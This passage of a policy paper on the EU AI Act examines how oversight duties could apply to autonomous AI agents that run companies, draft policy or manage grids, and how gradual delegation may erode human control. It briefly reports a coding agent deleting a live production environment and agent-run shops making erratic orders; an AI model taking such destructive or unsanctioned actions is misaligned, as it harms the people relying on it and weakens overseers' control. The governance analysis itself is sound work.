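Of the rules considered here, company law comes closest to a safeguard against this build-up, because it concerns the company as a whole. In Germany, for example, only natural persons can sit on the management board of a stock corporation. Section 91(2) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the board to set up a monitoring system for early detection of developments that threaten the company's survival. Dependence on agents that nobody understands could be such a development, and a board that ignored it might be liable to the company.

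But company law normally lets directors delegate decisions as long as they remain responsible for them. They may hand purchasing to an AI agent as they would to an employee, provided they supervise it properly, and courts usually leave them wide discretion in business matters. Directors owe these duties mainly to the company, so a board that delegated nearly everything, monitored the results and made good profits would probably have complied, even if few people in the company still made any decisions. National rules also differ, and company law does not govern ministries or town councils.

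### Taking functions back

The most practical reply is that delegation is reversible. The furniture maker can switch off an agent and hire people, and nothing in the Act prevents this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

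The longer the company waits to reverse the delegation, the harder it becomes. In 2028 a clerk could take over the packaging orders the same afternoon. In 2030 the company would have to recruit several buyers and teach them which suppliers deliver on time, while still bound by the contracts its agent had signed. It could do this for one function but could hardly do it for ten at once.

Undoing what an agent has done also takes people with the right skills. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon recovered, presumably because it still had engineers who knew how to rebuild what the agent had deleted. If the furniture maker stopped all its agents, it could still have nobody who knows how to buy timber.

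A company that has replaced its buyers with AI agents can reverse the decision by hiring buyers from its competitors. If the competitors have replaced their buyers too, there is nobody to hire, and new buyers take years to train. An industry may therefore not be able to reverse a change that any one company could reverse on its own.

Davidson argues that people can wait to address a gradual problem because they will have time to understand it and respond as it emerges. Waiting makes sense if somebody is tracking the trend, but the Act does not require companies to record how many functions they have delegated or how much their agents spend, nor does it require any authority to ask.

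## Changing the list or the trigger for oversight

The European Commission must review the high-risk list every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas of Annex III. To require oversight of an agent that runs a company, the EU's legislators would have to add an area or choose a different fact to trigger the oversight duty. No authority has to track how much a company delegates to AI.

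### What the Commission can add by itself

The Commission can add or modify a listed use by delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law under a power the legislators have granted. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, a copy of the provision on a non-profit's website, gives the conditions in Article 7(1). Both must hold:

- Area condition: the systems are intended for use in one of the eight areas.
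- Risk condition: they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already on the list.

The Commission must assess the risk condition against the eleven criteria in Article 7(2). Three of them are how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision that may cause harm, how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out of it, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The other criteria are the system's intended purpose, how widely people use it, the data it processes, the harm it has already caused, the harm it could cause, imbalances of power, its benefits, and the protection that EU law already gives.

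Autonomy can therefore affect which uses are added to the list, but not how a provider classifies a particular product. The criteria all apply to one kind of system at a time and don't cover how many other functions the same organisation has already handed over, so a delegated act could narrow the scope gap but not the unit gap.

The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 7, Article 112 or Annex III. It did postpone the high-risk chapter, which includes Article 7, so the Future of Life Institute dates that article's application to December 2027. But Article 97 grants the power from 2024, and the Commission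 writes as if it already has it, though nobody has tested this.

### The first annual review

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III, the high-risk list, needs amending. The first assessment, the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It recommends no change to the list.

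Many member states told the Commission that they saw no need to amend Annex III, and generally thought a change premature before the high-risk rules apply. About 20 percent of the 547 responses to a public consultation in the summer of 2025 suggested new or wider uses or questioned whether the annex needed new areas. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as content with the list, so the consultation gives only weak support for leaving it unchanged.

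The third source was a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The database recorded 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission judged that almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. It examined about 30 percent more closely, and a third of those, or roughly a tenth of the total, fell under the headings of Annex III.

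Several uses outside the high-risk list are now under observation, including debt collection, tenant screening, chatbots for mental support, decisions on firearms and driving licences, and AI in critical infrastructure that is not a safety component. None of them involves running a company or drafting policy.

The Commission's method was unlikely to find such cases. The database collects mostly media reports, and the Commission set aside hypothetical risks that had not yet caused harm. Newspapers don't report it when a finance director stops reading the budget. The incidents also end in May 2025, before Anthropic had published anything about its shop. The Commission says a new entry needs a "demonstrable and comparable risk", and that novelty or public concern is not enough. That standard is reasonable for a single dangerous product but works badly for a gradual change that may do little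 visible harm until late.

The next annual assessment is due in 2026. The Commission has asked national authorities, once enforcement starts, to watch for systems that fall within a listed area but not under a listed use. This could reveal gaps in recruitment or public benefits, but not in purchasing or company budgets, which are outside all the listed areas.

### The wider evaluation in 2028

Under Article 112, the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, whether to extend Annex III's area headings or add new ones. The Annex III rules will have applied for eight months by the first deadline, so the Commission may again hear that a change is premature.

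To add a new area, the Commission must propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council must adopt it. This can take less than eight months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the legislators signed it on 8 July 2026. They also used it to ban AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, addressing a gap that the Commission had also identified in its review. But governments wanted its postponement passed before a fixed deadline, and the images had identifiable victims, whereas an entry for company operations would have neither advantage.

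### Testing an entry for company operations

Suppose the Commission wanted to add "AI systems intended to manage an undertaking's operations" to Annex III by delegated act.

The entry would fail the area condition. The closest area is employment and workers' management, since running a company usually includes managing its staff. But most staff-management functions are already on the list, and the other functions the entry would add, such as purchasing, pricing and investment, are not workers' management. Critical infrastructure could cover the operations of a water company but not those of a furniture maker. Essential services could cover how a bank treats its borrowers. The other five areas have nothing to do with running a business. If the Commission adopted the entry anyway, the Court of Justice could annul it for exceeding the delegated power.

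An agent running an ordinary company would probably fail the risk condition too. Its autonomy and its staff's dependence on its decisions count in favour of listing it, but customers and suppliers can usually go elsewhere, and most of the damage is financial. The agent-run shop and café have lost money, ordered thousands of napkins and sent the police a drawing of an imaginary street, all of which is much less serious than wrongly refusing someone asylum. An agent that runs the only hospital in a region might meet the condition, but the Commission would have to write the entry for that case.

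Narrower entries could meet the area condition. Under employment, the Commission could list systems intended to recommend closures that lead to redundancies. That would settle whether an investment agent that proposes shutting a warehouse is high-risk. Under critical infrastructure, it could list systems that ration water or electricity in a shortage. The Commission would still have to show that each kind of system poses a risk comparable to that of systems already listed.

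The general entry needs new, carefully worded legislation. In EU competition law, an undertaking is anyone engaged in economic activity, including a self-employed plumber, and software that reorders flour for a bakery arguably manages its operations. Legislators would need a threshold to exclude such cases, such as the company's size or the amount of money an agent may commit. Providers would then have a reason to sell separate agents for purchasing, pricing and budgets, none of which manages the company alone. Under the Commission's rule on linked components, these agents could count as one system, but only if they act together for the listed purpose.

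### Autonomy as the trigger

Oversight could instead depend on how much an agent does without asking. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent consults an approver only at certain points, while an observer can do little more than watch and press an emergency stop. The paper proposes certificates that state an agent's level, not a legal duty of oversight, but a legislator could use the same scale to set one. Nannini and colleagues mention an OECD typology that also sorts agents partly by autonomy.

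An authority would measure how many actions the agent takes, how much money it commits between human decisions, and how many of those actions nobody can undo. Much of this is visible in logs. Article 22 of the GDPR is already a rule of this kind, since it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

The obvious way to avoid the trigger is to appoint someone who approves everything. Legislators could reduce this problem by adopting the SCHUFA judgment's test of whether the person really influences the result, but that is expensive to check at thousands of companies. Customers can also change an agent's settings after the sale, so the duty would fit the deployer better than the provider. A workable rule might let the deployer choose between having a person examine each consequential action and running the agent freely while meeting the oversight duty.

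### A scored impact assessment

Canada's Treasury Board issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. Before using a system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its questions include how the system affects people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects last, and whether they are reversible. The score puts the system on one of four levels. The last column below gives the human involvement that the directive originally required at each level.

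| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | System may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | System may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
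| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |

This is stricter than Article 14 for levels III and IV, and looser for levels I and II. Article 14 requires that people can intervene in a hiring decision, but not that they make it. The questions overlap with the criteria in Article 7(2), but the Commission applies those criteria once to a whole category of systems, whereas a Canadian department answers the questions for each system. The scale also counts the economic interests of organisations, so the harm a bad decision could do to a company can raise the score.

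Departments score their own systems, which is the scheme's weak point. A department that reaches 80 percent of the available points for its safeguards also has 15 percent deducted from its impact score. A system at 55 percent then drops from level III to level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Departments must publish their results, so journalists and researchers can challenge a score that looks too low, but a company would resist publishing an assessment of its purchasing agent. The directive also has a limit much like Annex III's, since it covers administrative decisions about clients but not drafting a regulation or setting a budget. The EU could adopt the scoring without that limit.

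### Model capability

The Act already uses capability to decide which model developers have to manage systemic risk. The same threshold could trigger oversight of products, so that any agent running on a model with systemic risk would need people who can stop it. An authority would measure the computing power used in training, or the model's results in tests. The customer would only have to look the model up on the list of such models that the Commission has to publish.

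This trigger would be the easiest of the four to check. The Omnibus has further simplified supervision by making the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

But a model's capability has little to do with the stakes of the agent's task. A newsletter-writing tool that uses an advanced model would need human oversight, while an agent that spends 18 million euros on timber using a smaller model would not. Companies could avoid the duty by choosing a model just under the threshold, and they would give up less performance each year as developers learn to build equally good models with less computing power.

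### An organisation's reliance on AI

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of AI decisions and unsupervised spending as indicators. A legislator could also use them as a trigger, requiring a company to appoint overseers, or keep staff who can take over, once agents commit more than, say, a quarter of its spending.

EU financial law already does something similar. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts for digital services and mark which ones support critical or important functions. For those functions, firms must have an exit strategy and consider whether they are becoming too dependent on one supplier. An agent that a bank buys as a digital service would normally be in the register. A financial supervisor can therefore ask a bank for much of the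 information that nobody can ask the furniture maker to provide.

DORA measures dependence on outside suppliers, however, and a bank whose staff no longer understand an agent built in-house might have few entries in its register. A direct measure of AI decisions would run into the problem of the manager who signs everything. Companies could also outsource purchasing to a contractor that uses agents, or divide the agents among subsidiaries. An authority would have to look inside the company to verify any of the figures, and the Act's product-based supervision does not prepare it to do that.

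### Four agents under five triggers

The table applies each trigger to four agents. The hiring agent ranks applicants, and a recruiter examines the shortlist. The operations agent buys, sets prices and plans budgets for a furniture maker without asking anyone, and has no part in staff decisions. The drafting agent writes a decree that officials edit and a minister signs. The grid agent adjusts power flows every few minutes to reduce costs, and operators do not approve each step. The results are estimates and depend on these assumptions.

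| Trigger | Hiring | Company operations | Policy drafting | Grid optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present list | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| Autonomy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scored impact assessment | Yes | Probably not; effects mostly financial | Yes, if the score counts everyone the decree affects | Yes |
| Model capability | Only with an advanced model | Only with an advanced model | Only with an advanced model | Unlikely with a specialised model |
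| Reliance on AI | No, if it is the only agent | Yes | Only if officials could not draft without it | Yes, if operators could not run the grid without it |

The Omnibus makes the grid agent's place on the present list doubtful. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but Article 6(1b) makes it one if its failure would endanger health and safety. A grid agent that can cause a long winter blackout seems to meet that condition. It also acts on its forecasts, so its link to harm is much more direct than that of the forecasting tool the Commission's draft excludes. Article 6(1b) also suggests that the Commission can keep treating software that tunes a gas appliance as high-risk, because the risk of a dangerous failure still makes a system a safety component.

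Replacing the list with an autonomy test would exempt the hiring agent from oversight, even though a recruiter who reads its shortlist may follow it too readily. Autonomy is more useful as an additional trigger. Only the scored assessment has a good chance of covering the decree, because its score can reflect how many people a rule affects, even though a minister signs the rule. Reliance is the only trigger that accounts for an organisation's other agents, but it is also the hardest to verify.

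### What the reformers propose

The best-known proposals for agents would leave Annex III unchanged. In 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published *Ahead of the Curve*, a report on how the Act applies to agents. It relies on four measures: risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls on deployment and human oversight. Model developers would build the basic infrastructure for these measures, system providers would adapt it to their products, and deployers would apply it in operation. The report also argued that an agent built on a general-purpose model should count as high-risk unless the provider had deliberately excluded high-risk uses. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft now takes much the same position.

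Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt draw three lessons in the last part of their 2026 paper. Besides doubting rules built around separate models and systems, they argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve the problem of many companies sharing responsibility for one agent. They also argue that regulators who check only from time to time lack the tools to oversee agents and intervene in what they do. The last lesson goes further than Article 14 because it concerns a public authority's ability to step in as well as the deployer's.

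Gardhouse and Oueslati, both of The Future Society, want the technical standards for high-risk systems to explain how people can oversee autonomous agents, how providers should manage data that an agent collects continuously, and what accuracy means for tasks with no single right answer. They also want the AI Office to tell model developers how to reduce the risk of losing control of agents, and who is responsible when several agents together cause harm even though no single output is harmful.

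The standards could make Article 14 much more useful for a hiring agent, for example by specifying automatic logging and alarms for unusual behaviour. Most of the standards are unfinished, so there is still time to include this. But Nannini and colleagues quote The Future Society's conclusion that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", and no standard can extend Article 14 to a purchasing agent. Guidance on agents that interact comes closer to addressing the unit gap, since the furniture maker's dependence on one supplier came from several reasonable decisions. But the guidance would bind only the developers of the most advanced models, who do not see how a customer combines its agents.

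### The case for a closed list

A provider can compare its product with 25 listed uses before it spends money on compliance. Under a test of autonomy or reliance, its duties would depend on what customers do later, and it might learn that it had broken the law only after a customer changed a setting. A closed list also limits the cost of documentation, conformity assessment and registration to a small part of the market. The European Commission calls the scope of the high-risk class "limited and proportionate". The list is easier to enforce too, because an authority can check a product's intended purpose in its manual and on its website.

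That matters because the authorities are not ready even for the present list, which was one reason for the Omnibus. The Commission's explanation of its proposal, available on IPEX, where EU parliaments exchange documents, also reports delays in appointing the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. If the EU cannot yet supervise 25 uses, adding every autonomous agent might create a duty that nobody checks.

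Lighter rules also have political support. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Besides the postponement, the proposal included simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies and lighter registration for exempted systems, according to a summary held by the Austrian Parliament. The Act's core requirements did not change, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Legislators did not shorten Annex III when they amended the Act, which suggests that the list has more support than the procedures around it. Article 7(3) still lets the Commission remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and its removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

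Legal certainty is a weaker argument for keeping the list than it appears. The Commission's draft runs to 451 paragraphs but leaves doubt about general-purpose assistants, sole traders and a warehouse closure. The list gives a clear answer for purchasing, but that clarity matters little to someone who thinks the answer is wrong. Still, a provider of purchasing software can rely on that answer, and only model capability, among the other triggers, would give the provider an equally firm one at the time of sale.

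The argument from cost holds only if oversight comes with all the other high-risk duties. Legislators could separate it and require only a working stop function and a named, competent person for agents that commit large sums or take irreversible actions. They did this for transparency, since Article 50 applies even to chatbots that are not high-risk. The Act already encourages voluntary codes of conduct under which companies apply the high-risk requirements to other systems. The Commission must evaluate how well these codes work by 2 August 2028, when its report on new areas is also due.
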